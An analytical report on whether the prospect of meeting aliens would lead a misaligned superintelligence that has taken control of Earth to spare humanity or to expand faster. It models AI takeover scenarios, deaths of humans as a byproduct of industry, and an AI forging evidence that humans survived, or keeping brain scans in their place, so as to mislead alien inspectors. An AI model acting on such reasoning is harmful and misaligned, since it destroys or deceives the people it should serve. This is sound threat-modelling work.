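# Would expecting to meet aliens make a misaligned AI spare humanity or expand faster?

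## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than humans and whose goals do not include human welfare. Most writing about such systems is about whether people can avoid building one, or keep control of it if they do. A smaller debate is about whether, if both efforts fail, the possible existence of aliens would change what the AI does with the people it has defeated.

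Suppose an AI has taken control of Earth and is building space probes. It has found no sign of alien life, but the universe is large, and it thinks it may meet another civilization one day, perhaps hundreds of millions of years from now. Eight billion people are still alive. The AI can leave them on a habitable Earth, which means keeping its industry out of their way, or it can use the planet as raw material. Some writers think the prospect of meeting aliens would make the AI more likely to leave people alone, because the aliens might judge it by how it treated its makers. Others think the same prospect would make it expand faster, and that Earth would be among the first things it used up.

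### The premises

The reputation argument is the claim that the AI would spare humans so that civilizations it meets later treat it better. It needs four premises:

1. The AI has a real chance of meeting an alien civilization, or an AI that such a civilization has built.
2. Those it meets can find out how it treated humans.
3. They will treat it better for having shown restraint.
4. The better treatment is worth more to the AI than the restraint cost.

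The argument that the AI would spare humanity depends mostly on the claim that aliens would reward restraint. That claim would be true if there were a shared rule to do so. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a 2025 proposal to broadcast a message to the stars before any takeover, includes a rule under which recipients should treat an AI more favorably if it has treated its creators well, and humanity will do the same for any AI the recipients create. Humanity's promise is not worth much to the aliens, because humanity may be extinct when the message arrives. But the text would also end up in the AI's training data, so it might influence the AI on Earth even if no alien ever picked it up.

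The race argument is the claim that expecting rivals would make the AI expand at full speed and use up Earth early. A rival here is an alien civilization, or its AI, that competes for the same matter and space. The premises are:

1. Rivals will claim whatever the AI has not claimed by the time they arrive.
2. The AI therefore loses resources for good whenever it delays its expansion.
3. A fast start takes a great deal of energy and matter, and the AI gets these soonest from what lies close by.
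4. Earth lies close by, so the AI uses it early.
5. Rivals attack whatever they detect, so a record of kindness buys nothing from them.

The claim that civilizations attack on sight comes from the dark forest hypothesis, which holds that civilizations stay hidden and destroy any others they detect because they can't verify each other's intentions. One can accept this claim without accepting that an AI has reason to expand quickly, and vice versa.

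Nate Soares describes an AI in a hurry to expand in a 2023 parable, which he reprints in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI escapes, burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, and pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently. It uses the energy to calculate quickly and to leave at as close to the speed of light as it can manage, so that it can take apart other stars, including some with young alien civilizations around them. These aliens are its victims, and it hurries without fearing any rival. An AI that wants as much matter as possible already has a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Rivals would add to the hurry, and only that extra hurry supports the race argument.

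### Why an indifferent AI kills people

Both arguments assume that an AI will kill humans if it has no reason to spare them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that if AIs hold effectively all power, do not care about humans and face no outside incentive to keep them alive, everyone dies, probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion. The AI need not hate humans or even intend to kill them.

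The simplest byproduct is heat. Nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat, and thermodynamics does not allow any technology to get rid of it completely. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modeled what this does to an Earth-like planet. The surface warms until it radiates away as much energy as it takes in, which gives

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{4}{1-A}\,\frac{Q}{S}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

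Here $T_0$ is the average surface temperature without waste heat (288 kelvin for Earth), $\Delta T$ is the warming, $Q$ is the waste heat per square meter, $S$ is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square meter) and $A$ is the fraction of that sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3). Human industry now releases about 0.04 watts per square meter, which causes negligible warming. One danger threshold that Balbi and Lingam discuss is a warming of 12 kelvin, at which heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. The formula gives a $Q$ of about 42 watts per square meter for that warming, roughly a thousand times today's figure.

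Energy use that grows 1% a year would take about 700 years to reach a thousand times today's level. But a thousandfold increase is only ten doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would get there in ten years. Balbi and Lingam had technological species in general in mind and don't discuss AI takeover. Their formula also describes a planet whose temperature has already settled, whereas real oceans would delay the warming. It does establish that industry growing fast enough on a planet's surface makes the planet unlivable without anyone choosing that outcome.

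If the AI put its factories in space instead, it could still deprive Earth of sunlight. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's entire energy output. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that building one around the Sun, or taking the Sun apart, would freeze any biosphere the AI had not already burned for fuel. Competition would give the AI more reason to do either, since more machines and better technology give an advantage over other agents. But according to *On Eating the Sun*, even a single coordinated, cautious regime would probably go ahead, because it could later convert its machines into other ones.

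An AI collecting the Sun's energy could leave a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the belief that the solar system is big enough for an AI to do this without any motive. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so the AI would give up that share of its energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to every stranger who could use it. The analogy works against the belief Yudkowsky is criticizing, but it doesn't answer the reputation argument, which offers the AI a motive.

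An AI could also use Earth's own material, including its metal, rock and living things. According to a figure given from memory in *But why would the AI kill us?*, burning a square meter of biosphere releases ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight delivers to the same area. An AI that already has the Sun would gain little from this, because the whole Sun puts out as much energy in about four ten-thousandths of a second as Earth intercepts in ten days. In its first weeks, before it has collectors in space, the AI might value the same fuel much more. So the value of Earth's material depends heavily on timing, and it peaks when a racing AI would be most impatient.

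Humans could also be a danger to the AI. Having built one superintelligence, they may build another, so an AI that leaves them free has to monitor them or accept that risk.

### What light speed does to both arguments

Neither probes nor signals can travel faster than light. An AI looking at a galaxy 100 million light-years away sees it as it was 100 million years ago. If a civilization there launched probes toward Earth at 99% of the speed of light, the first light from the launch would reach Earth only about a million years before the probes did. Until that light arrived, 100 million years after the launch, the sky in that direction would look empty. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence against fast-moving rivals, and the AI faces an open roster, meaning it can never know that it has detected everyone able to act on it.

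*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes using this ignorance to protect humanity. If humans have sent a message to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, the AI must wait some five million years for the round trip before it can conclude that no one is there. This delay is supposed to lower the short-term payoff from destroying humans. The effect is probably small, because silence after five million years would show only that nobody had answered, and an AI in a hurry would act on its estimate of the probability long before then.

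The premise that aliens can find out how humans fared assumes more than it first appears to, because news can't travel faster than light. If the AI's frontier moves at nearly that speed, aliens in its path see the light of the takeover only shortly before the probes arrive, which leaves them little time to look for themselves. They can send someone to inspect Earth, but they have to wait for the journey. Otherwise they depend on records that the AI carries, and the AI has an obvious interest in what those records contain.

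### Causal and acausal reasons

The reasons so far are causal, meaning that someone the AI physically meets learns that it spared humans and treats it better as a result. Other work considers acausal reasons, which involve agents that never meet or exchange signals. An AI might suppose that other AIs, far beyond its reach, reason much as it does and face the same choice about their own creators. Its decision is then evidence about theirs, somewhat as a person's own choice is evidence of what an identical twin in another room will choose. If it wants those AIs to show restraint, it has a reason to show restraint itself, even without any contact.

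Writers often combine the two. *Message to Any Future AI*, which is addressed to the AI, proposes a "great universal deal" that includes humans, AIs, aliens and the owners of any simulation the AI might be living in. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes between payment by aliens the AI encounters in this universe, acausal compensation, and the possibility that the AI cares about humans a little for its own reasons. Its guess is that about half of the people now living would die in an AI takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction. That guess covers all the possible motives together, so it doesn't show how much of the survival is due to aliens.

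This report considers only causal reasons. The distinction matters because light speed, the date of a first meeting and the hostility of neighbors directly affect causal reasons, while an acausal reason could hold even if the AI never met any aliens.

### A test for restraint

One inequality puts both arguments on the same scale. It is a bookkeeping device, not a result from the literature. The AI spares humans if

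$$p \times b > s$$

where $p$ is the chance of meeting a civilization that learns of the restraint and rewards it, $b$ is the share of the AI's resources that the reward is worth, and $s$ is the share it loses by sparing humans. *Message to Any Future AI* contains the same thought in words, in its claim that human existence has a higher marginal utility for the AI than human atoms do.

The chance $p$ is the product of three chances: that the AI meets aliens, that they then learn the truth, and that they then reward it. If each is one in ten, $p$ is one in a thousand. The loss $s$ includes the sunlight and matter the AI gives up, the resources it uses to guard against a second superintelligence, and the delay cost, which is the share of all the resources it could ever obtain that it loses by starting its expansion later. $b$ covers only the difference that restraint makes. *Won’t AIs need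 the rule of law?*, from the same supplement as Soares's parable, suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. If alien AIs could do that, they would have less need of the AI's history, and $b$ would be smaller.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the reward is worth 1% of the AI's resources. If sparing humans requires only Yudkowsky's gap in the Dyson sphere, the AI should spare them whenever $p$ exceeds about one in 22 million. If sparing them also delays the expansion and the total loss is 0.01% of its resources, $p$ has to exceed one in a hundred.

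Aliens might also respond badly to restraint. They could take it for weakness and attack, or use the surviving humans as a lever against the AI. So the test needs a matching term:

$$p \times b - q \times h > s$$

with $q$ the chance of meeting a civilization that punishes or exploits restraint, and $h$ the share of resources the AI loses to it. This term can do a lot of damage. An AI with no idea whether aliens admire restraint or despise it might set the two products equal. They cancel, and then even the $77 is too much.

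| Premise | What it does to the test |
|---|---|
| The AI may meet aliens | Raises $p$, but also $q$ and, if they are rivals, $s$ |
| Aliens can find out how humans fared | Raises $p$, and $q$ with it |
| Aliens treat the AI better for restraint | Raises $p$ and sets the size of $b$ |
| The reward is worth more than the restraint cost | Is the inequality itself |
| Rivals claim whatever the AI leaves | Raises $s$ through the delay cost |
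| Nearby matter gives speed, so Earth goes early | Raises $s$, if sparing Earth really slows the start |
| Rivals attack on sight | Pushes $p$ toward zero and may raise $q$ |

The test also assumes that the AI values twice as many resources twice as much. An AI that was especially averse to losing everything, and thought restraint would help protect it from hostile aliens, would be willing to give up more resources through restraint than it expected to gain on average.

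"Sparing" humanity can also mean different things, each with its own $s$ and $b$. Leaving people on a habitable Earth would take the most resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, could keep everyone alive. An AI could house people in shelters using closer to that much power, or store scans of their brains and use the whole planet. We don't know whether aliens would reward the last two options as much, but an AI that expected them to would have no reason to leave Earth habitable.

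## Arguments that an AI would spare humans for its reputation

People who make the reputation argument have mostly addressed it to the AI, hoping that it will find the text in its training data. The argument can show that an AI could have a motive to spare humans, but the strength of that motive depends on what aliens could see, what they would infer from it, and why they would care.

### How the argument developed

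Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, released a version of *Message to Any Future AI* in November 2017. It offers the AI about forty reasons to keep humans alive. Most have the form of Pascal's wager, in that each is unlikely to hold but the AI would give up almost nothing by acting on it. One reader objected that someone pleading for his life is biased, so the AI should discount whatever he tells it. Turchin replied that some of his points, such as offers of a deal, don't depend on his motives. The objection also does little to weaken the points about aliens, since a superintelligence can work out for itself whether aliens would reward restraint, though an AI that can do this hardly needs the text. Turchin wrote for a "Young AI", which is smarter than humans but still improving itself. He puts the chance that his message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%.

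The 2021 version of *Message to Any Future AI* suggests that aliens might take the survival of humans and their values as evidence that the AI is benevolent. It also suggests that aliens might buy information about humans, or even the humans themselves. Buyers might be just as happy with a good copy, whereas aliens judging the AI would care about what it did.

An open letter to a future superintelligence, published in 2023, adds that if the AI kills people and takes what they own, other powerful agents may doubt that it will respect their property. The letter also suggests that humans could serve as ambassadors to biological aliens, who might be distant relatives of humans if life once spread from planet to planet. Its most original argument concerns the AI's own machines, not aliens. The speed of light will limit the AI's control over machines it sends far away, and a custom against killing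 one's creator would make it safer from them. A later reworking of the letter, *Epistle to the Successor*, also asks the AI not to endanger the ecological conditions that people need, which comes closer to asking it to spare Earth.

According to a published rebuttal, also written with an AI reader in mind, the AI might have reasons to keep some humans, but not billions of them, just as conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion sloths. It could keep a few thousand people in a space habitat and shut off their life support if they caused trouble. The rebuttal's other argument is that most aliens will probably be machines, so an AI that offended the few sympathetic to biological life could ally with the rest. The claim about aliens is a guess, but the point about numbers is a good one. The 2023 letter's remarks on aliens don't establish how many people the AI would have to keep,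 or in what conditions.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a broadcast meant to give aliens a rule to follow, whereas the earlier texts could only guess at their attitudes. Most of the broadcast, however, is a warning. As Turchin had described in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, a radio message could contain the design of an AI that copies itself once someone builds it. The broadcast would therefore tell aliens never to run or build anything from Earth until they have verified that no malicious AI controls the planet.

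This advice is hard to reconcile with the rule about rewarding good treatment. Aliens who follow it will distrust an AI that radios them to say its humans are thriving, because a murderous AI would send the same message. Critics of the proposal also doubt that a signal could reach Andromeda with any strength, and point out that the AI would learn nothing about aliens from sending it. A defender compared the broadcast to shouting out of an open window that Jack is in the room and about to kill you. You don't know whether the police are outside, but you hope Jack will consider that they might be. But Jack already knows that police exist and what they do to murderers, whereas the AI doesn't know whether aliens exist or what they would do to an AI that killed humanity.

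The most developed version of the argument is that an AI has reason to keep its makers alive as insurance, a policy called "preserve progenitors". The AI doesn't know who else exists, where they are or how they reason. Some of them may be AIs that stayed loyal to their own makers, and these might punish or exclude an AI that killed its makers. Keeping humans alive would reduce that risk and take few resources. Proponents concede that the incentive is weakest for an AI that considers only what its actions cause, which is the kind of AI at issue here. They also concede that the policy could leave people with anything from a thriving civilization to bare subsistence.

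These arguments would be more convincing if powerful civilizations shared norms. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how norms could emerge among the "cosmic host", his term for the entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the owners of a simulation or gods. They might share norms because advanced societies converge on the same values, because they meet and work out rules as countries do, or because each predicts the others' choices and adjusts its own. A newcomer would have a self-interested reason to follow the norms if they affected how others treated it.

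But much of the case for a cosmic host rests on simulators and other universes, which no probe from Earth will encounter. Bostrom writes that it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilizations. The norms he sketches are about cooperating, being modest and not asserting oneself too much, and he doesn't propose one against killing one's creators. An AI could violate all the norms he sketches by taking every galaxy it can reach, even if it left eight billion people living comfortably on Earth.

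### What aliens could observe

Imagine that the AI expands at 99% of the speed of light and meets aliens after a billion years. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the border between them is 990 million light-years from Earth. Light that arrives at the border at time $T$ after the start of the expansion, when the frontier moves at speed $v$, left Earth at

$$t = T\left(1 - \frac{v}{c}\right)$$

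where $c$ is the speed of light. Here $t$ is 10 million years. The aliens can watch what happened on Earth for the first 10 million years after the expansion began, and nothing after that. If the AI had expanded at half the speed of light, they could watch the first 500 million years.

At that distance, aliens would need a telescope mirror about 32,000 kilometers across, two and a half times as wide as Earth, to separate Earth from the Sun in visible light. It would collect roughly one photon of sunlight reflected by Earth every ten seconds. Over several years this might be enough to detect oxygen in the atmosphere, if the aliens could block the Sun's glare. To see Earth as more than a point, they would need an array some 370 million kilometers across. An advanced civilization might build one, but it would learn much more about the planet than about the people on it.

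The AI can't stop radio broadcasts that left Earth before its takeover, and if they are strong enough to detect, the aliens will receive them before its probes arrive. The 2023 letter suggests that aliens could use these signals to tell whether the humans they meet are survivors or recent re-creations. That seems optimistic, because an AI that had kept genomes, recordings and brain scans could produce people who matched the broadcasts very well.

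*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* raises the possibility that nearby aliens are already observing Earth, and *Message to Any Future AI* discusses the "zoo hypothesis" that they watch without interfering. Turchin puts the probability that aliens are here below 1%. If they were here, they would have a record that the AI couldn't edit, and the AI would have to worry about them immediately instead of in a billion years.

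Otherwise the aliens can send an inspector, but traveling from the border to Earth and reporting back would take almost two billion years. The Sun brightens by about 10% every billion years, which will probably make Earth too hot for people unless someone intervenes. Humans would also have changed a great deal by then, unless the AI prevented it. So an AI that still had humans to show after a billion years would have managed them closely, and the inspector would have to judge whether it had treated them well or merely preserved them.

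Proponents of preserving progenitors worry that the AI could alter people's brains so that they appear happy on camera, or kill everyone and fabricate evidence of their survival. If aliens expect fabrication, they may not ask for evidence at all, and then the AI has no reason to keep anyone alive. The proponents' best reply is that an AI that really had preserved its makers would want to make this easy to check, by welcoming observers and building durable records. They admit that this is a weak point in their argument.

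There is a better reply, which is that forgery saves the AI very little. By the estimate in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, letting sunlight through to Earth costs the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. Let $d$ be the chance that aliens who would have rewarded restraint discover the forgery and withhold the reward. If forging costs nothing, real restraint is still the better choice when

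$$p \times b \times d > s$$

where $p$, $b$ and $s$ are, as before, the chance of a reward, its size and the cost of sparing humans. Take a reward of 1% and a $p$ of one in a thousand, both invented. Then the AI should keep real humans if the forgery has more than about a one in 22,000 chance of being discovered. So the AI has little reason to cheat while sparing humans is this cheap. If a race makes it expensive, cheating becomes more tempting.

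### Why cheap restraint proves little

Even if the aliens knew for certain that the AI had spared its makers, they would still have to decide what this implies about how it would treat the aliens themselves.

A costly signal is an act that reveals what kind of agent one is because other kinds would find it too expensive to copy. The economist Michael Spence described the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can learn from a degree even if the education was useless, provided that able people find it easier to get one. For the AI, we can distinguish "keepers", which honor agreements even when breaking them would pay, from "breakers", which don't. Sparing humans separates them if

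$$s_{\text{keeper}} < p \times b < s_{\text{breaker}}$$

so that restraint is worth the price for a keeper and not for a breaker. With the same invented numbers, $p \times b$ is one in 100,000, which is about 22,000 times what the sunlight costs. A breaker would pay that without hesitation. Since both kinds of AI spare their makers, the aliens learn nothing from the fact that this one did.

Proponents of preserving progenitors acknowledge this difficulty. A billionaire who gives away a tiny fraction of a fortune for reputation hasn't shown much generosity, so they suggest that the AI could send a clearer signal by treating humans far more generously. This would work only if generosity required a greater sacrifice from breakers than from keepers. Otherwise, breakers would be just as generous whenever the reward outweighed the sacrifice.

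The humans benefit from being spared even if the AI is insincere. But if every AI spares humans, whether aliens keep rewarding this depends on how common keepers are. Suppose aliens gain as much from trusting a keeper as they lose from trusting a breaker. They would then trust an AI only if it is more likely than not to be a keeper.

If 60% of AIs are keepers, the aliens trust any AI that has done nothing to arouse suspicion. An AI that killed its makers arouses suspicion, because almost every other AI spared its makers as a precaution. In this case even breakers spare their makers to avoid losing the aliens' trust, although sparing them doesn't help the aliens tell keepers from breakers.

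If only 10% of AIs are keepers, the aliens won't trust an AI merely for sparing its makers when all AIs do so. If all keepers spared their makers and no breakers did, restraint would prove that an AI was a keeper, so breakers would start copying it. They can copy it until half of the AIs with surviving makers are breakers, which happens when one breaker in nine spares its makers and the other eight kill theirs.

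The model assumes that an AI that keeps its agreements would also spare its makers. But such an AI may never have made an agreement with humans, in which case killing them would break no promise. How it treated people who could neither bargain with it nor hurt it is also weak evidence of how it would treat a civilization that can do both. And it may have rewritten itself many times in the billion years before the meeting, so that the AI that meets the aliens has little in common with the one that decided whether to spare humans.

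Sparing humans might be better evidence of patience. The AI gives up resources now and gets its reward in a billion years. If it discounted benefits by one part in a hundred million per year, it would value the reward at about 1/22,000 of its full size, which, with the numbers above, would only just make up for the resources it gave up. Any less patient AI would kill its makers. Patience is useful in a partner, because an agent that cares about the distant future has more to lose by ruining a relationship. But an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips may be perfectly patient too.

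### Would a race make the signal more informative?

If rivals are coming, an AI that spares humans may give up much more than a little sunlight, because sparing them may delay its expansion. This might make sparing humans a credible signal after all, since a sacrifice that seriously hurts the AI should be more convincing than one that doesn't.

Sparing humans would be stronger evidence about an AI if it required a larger sacrifice, but mostly because fewer AIs would do it. If delay raised the sacrifice to 0.01% of the AI's resources, that would be ten times the expected reward of one in 100,000. An AI that cared only about resources would then kill its makers. Only AIs with some other reason to spare their makers would do so, and aliens could learn a lot from meeting one. But the reputation argument was supposed to save people whose AI has no other reason to spare them, and those people would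 be dead.

In a middle range, a race helps both the aliens and the humans, provided that delay hurts untrustworthy AIs more than trustworthy ones. Bostrom's distinction between goals that limited resources can satisfy and goals that always call for more shows how this could happen. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies. An AI with similar preferences would lose little by starting late, and it would also make a better neighbor, since it has less reason to take what belongs to others. A race could therefore reveal which AIs have modest goals, if the expected reward was large enough to outweigh their losses from delay but too small to outweigh the losses of other AIs. A modest AI would then spare humans for the reward, but a misaligned AI with an unlimited appetite would not.

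The aliens would also have to know about the delay, which was the AI's main sacrifice. They could inspect an inhabited Earth, but the delay would leave almost no trace. If the AI waits ten years and then expands at nearly the speed of light, its frontier is ten light-years behind where it would have been. After a billion years, nobody could distinguish that gap from the frontier's ordinary irregularities. The aliens would also have to know that the AI believed it was in a race, because an AI that thought it was alone would have considered the same delay much less of a sacrifice.

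### Why would aliens reward restraint?

Aliens who care about other species might reward the AI just for sparing humans, but it may not meet many of them. Turchin (2018) writes in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that any extraterrestrials whose influence can reach us most likely exist as AIs. If alignment is as hard for aliens as it seems to be for humans, many of those AIs killed their own makers. Those that did would have no sympathy for humans and no wish to promote a norm that condemned what they had done.

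Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all alignment failures, in every civilization, produce AIs with the same goal. A host made up of such AIs might prefer humanity to fail at alignment too, because that would add another AI that shares their goal. If failures instead produce AIs with several competing, resource-hungry goals, the host might prefer humanity to succeed. In both cases, the host would not care about human survival for its own sake, and would probably care most about how cooperative the new AI is.

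So the reward has to come from self-interest, and economists have studied how self-interested agents come to value a reputation. The standard example is a chain store with a branch in each of twenty towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If one opens, the chain decides whether to start a price war, which would hurt both of them. In the last town a price war is pointless because there are no later competitors to deter. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town is pointless too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never starts a price war and a competitor opens a shop in every town.

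David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), showed how a little uncertainty changes this. Suppose that competitors think there is a small chance $\delta$ that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early on, since competitors who see it fight will think it more likely to be the aggressive kind. In Kreps and Wilson's model a competitor stays out as long as

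$$\delta > a^{\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of towns left, including this one, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when entry is more attractive. If $a$ is one half, a one in a thousand chance that the chain is aggressive keeps competitors out until only nine towns are left. In the same year the four economists jointly published a version about cooperation. If each of two players thinks there is a small chance that the other will always return cooperation for cooperation, two selfish players can cooperate for most of a long series of dealings.

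Thus a selfish alien AI could have reason to reward restraint, and a selfish AI from Earth could have reason to show it, even if each is almost certain that the other is selfish. But the results require a long series of dealings in which later players see what happened earlier. Sparing humans is a single decision made before the AI has dealt with any aliens. Once the AI has shared a border with one civilization, the next would learn far more from its behavior there than from its treatment of humans a billion years earlier. Human survival would therefore matter most at the first meeting. News also travels slowly, so a civilization on the far side of the AI's territory might not hear for two billion years how the first meeting went.

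The mathematics of reputation does not favor kindness, and the chain store built its reputation by hurting competitors. If aliens are more likely to leave a dangerous neighbor alone, the AI might gain by looking ruthless, and killing its creators could help it do so. Which reputation helps more depends on how neighbors treat an agent they consider harmless, and if they attack any agent as soon as they see it, neither helps much. Researchers have run experiments on how reputation affects cooperation, but the subjects deal with each other many times within an hour or two.

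### Other ways to get the same benefits

The reputation argument is much weaker if AIs can inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might redesign themselves so that their honesty is easy to check.

Proponents of preserving an AI's creators reply that it would be dangerous for the AI to let a stranger inspect its mind. The AI would reveal its abilities, goals and any exploitable weaknesses without knowing whether the stranger was more advanced. A more advanced AI might also be able to fake an honest mind. The AI could instead point to living humans as evidence, without exposing itself.

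This reply is reasonable for first contact between strangers, but it doesn't address the jointly built AI, which would let each side keep its own mind closed. It also doesn't show that sparing humans would earn trust, since two AIs that don't dare to inspect each other's minds have good reason to suspect each other's museums too. They could instead build trust through small exchanges at the border, defensive positions and gradually larger commitments, none of which requires humans.

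A more serious problem for this argument is that the AI could store people as data instead of keeping them alive. Nate Soares has suggested that an AI which kills humanity might scan human brains first, in case it later meets aliens who want to buy the scans. Friendly aliens might then revive the people and house them. He doesn't regard this as humans trading with the AI. The people would be dead, and their future would depend entirely on the aliens' kindness and competence. *Message to Any Future AI* recommends that, as a last resort, an AI that must kill people should freeze or scan their brains so that it can reverse the decision. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humans.

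Aliens acting as customers may value scans as much as living people, and keeping only scans frees the whole planet for other uses. Aliens acting as judges would not see the two as equal. Scanning eight billion people and taking their planet would show them that the AI can plan ahead, but also how it treats those who can't resist. Aliens who wanted to protect the creators of AIs elsewhere might refuse to buy scans, since buying them rewards the AIs that make them. But refusing would leave the scanned people in storage, so kind aliens would find it hard to keep refusing, and an AI could predict that they would give in. The habitat with a few thousand people is a compromise that gives the AI living humans to show to judges and takes far fewer resources than sparing Earth.

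Another objection is that alien AIs might care as little about humans as people have cared about the welfare of honeybees, and so might not raise the treatment of humans in negotiations. Powerful agents seldom give up much in negotiations to protect weaker species. Australia, for example, has objected to Japanese whaling for decades and took Japan to court over it, but the two countries have remained close trading partners.

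This makes the reward small, but it may still be enough to justify sparing humans. Suppose the AI would lose a millionth of its resources if it met aliens who mildly disapproved, and that it has a one in a thousand chance of meeting them. The expected loss is one part in a billion, about twice what the AI would give up by leaving humans their sunlight. The reputation argument can therefore hold even if the aliens' preferences are very weak, as long as sparing humans takes almost none of the AI's resources and no equally weak preferences count against sparing them.

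### The value of postponing

An AI unsure whether sparing humans would help its reputation could wait, since it could still kill them later but couldn't undo killing them. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* uses this point to answer the objection that an AI can imagine as many remote reasons to kill humans as to keep them. It recommends that the AI postpone every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has completely explored the universe, whichever comes first.

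Waiting is valuable to the AI because of what it might learn. One reader of the 2023 letter, answering in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles, said it would keep humans around while it was uncertain, because that takes few resources. But it would soon be able to work out the best strategy, so its uncertainty wouldn't protect humans for long. This is correct for questions the AI can settle by thinking, but to find out whether aliens exist it has to look, which takes as long as light takes to arrive.

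Suppose the AI begins with a 10% probability that there are aliens it could meet, and searches a fraction $f$ of the places where they could be without finding any. By Bayes' rule the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-f)}{1-0.1\,f}$$

Suppose an AI starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that aliens exist. If it searches 90% of the places they could be and finds none, that chance falls to about 1.1%. Suppose also that aliens, if they exist, have a 1% chance of learning that the AI spared humans and rewarding it, and that the reward equals 1% of the AI's resources. If sparing humans takes only the sunlight that reaches Earth, it remains worthwhile until the AI has searched about 99.996% of the places. The AI might never get that far if new civilizations can keep appearing, because it can't yet see one that appeared recently in a distant galaxy. If sparing humans takes 0.01% of the AI's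 resources, the AI would kill them before searching anywhere.

Concern for its reputation among aliens stops giving the AI a reason to spare humans if it becomes confident enough that there are no aliens. How confident it has to be depends on how much it would give up by sparing humans. The concern can also disappear if the AI finds aliens and learns that they don't care how it treated humans. Brain scans weaken the argument even if the AI still expects to meet aliens who care, because an AI that can restore people later may not regard killing them as irreversible.

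Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If the AI delays its expansion for the sake of humans, some galaxies will move permanently out of its reach, and rivals may take others. An AI that is careful about acts it can't undo has to weigh those losses against the loss of humanity.

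## Arguments that rivals would make an AI expand as fast as it can

Expecting rivals could speed up an AI's expansion through choice or selection. An AI that wants resources may choose to hurry because rivals will take whatever it leaves unclaimed. This argument depends on the AI's goals and on what it expects of aliens. The argument from selection requires many groups of settlers that differ from one another. If some spread outward faster than others, the fast ones end up holding the frontier, whatever the original settlers wanted. Without further premises, neither argument shows that the AI would use up Earth.

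### Hurrying by choice

In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) worked out how a technologically mature civilization should compete for the universe. He assumes that nobody can gain by invading another's territory, because an owner who can turn matter into energy can also destroy what it has before an invader gets it. Under that assumption, territory goes to whoever arrives first. If two groups start from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans, the one with more resources can take everything by sending slightly faster probes to all the same destinations.

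Suppose a group turns a share $f$ of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

With $f$ at 0.27, the probes travel at about 96% of the speed of light. Building half as many probes raises their speed only to about 99%. Dust and radiation also become more dangerous at higher speeds, so at some point extra energy stops helping.

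Delaying departure can sometimes lead to an earlier arrival. Over a billion light-years, a gain in speed of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sends probes that reach a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years, or 214 if it first spent some years collecting resources from its surroundings. This is good support for the idea that a racing AI would use nearby matter first, although "nearby" here means neighboring stars.

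If the AI expects aliens, Sandberg advises it to concentrate on targets about as far away as the typical distance between civilizations. There is less to claim closer in, and rivals will probably have taken what lies farther out. If civilizations are so rare that no probe can ever cross the distance between them, the AI can ignore them.

How much an agent minds losing territory to aliens depends on what it values. In *What Is At Stake?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that aliens will fill the universe within about a billion years, whatever humans do. In his view, humans can affect only the lives of their own descendants until then and the mix of cultures after many civilizations meet. This may reassure someone who values alien lives, since the universe will not stay empty if humanity fails. But to an AI that wants only paperclips, a galaxy full of aliens is worth no more than an empty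 one. Aliens limit both the time it has to claim space and the amount it can hope to win.

### How selection produces speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how colonists would behave once a race to colonize space had gone on long enough for selection to determine who was in front. In the model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. The paper assumes that colonists have varied preferences and are free to act on them, that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it.

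Each colony has to decide how long to stay and what kind of seeds to launch. Staying longer gives it more resources but delays the launch. Faster or sturdier seeds use more resources, so it can build fewer of them. Longer flights mean fewer stops, but more seeds break down or hit something on the way.

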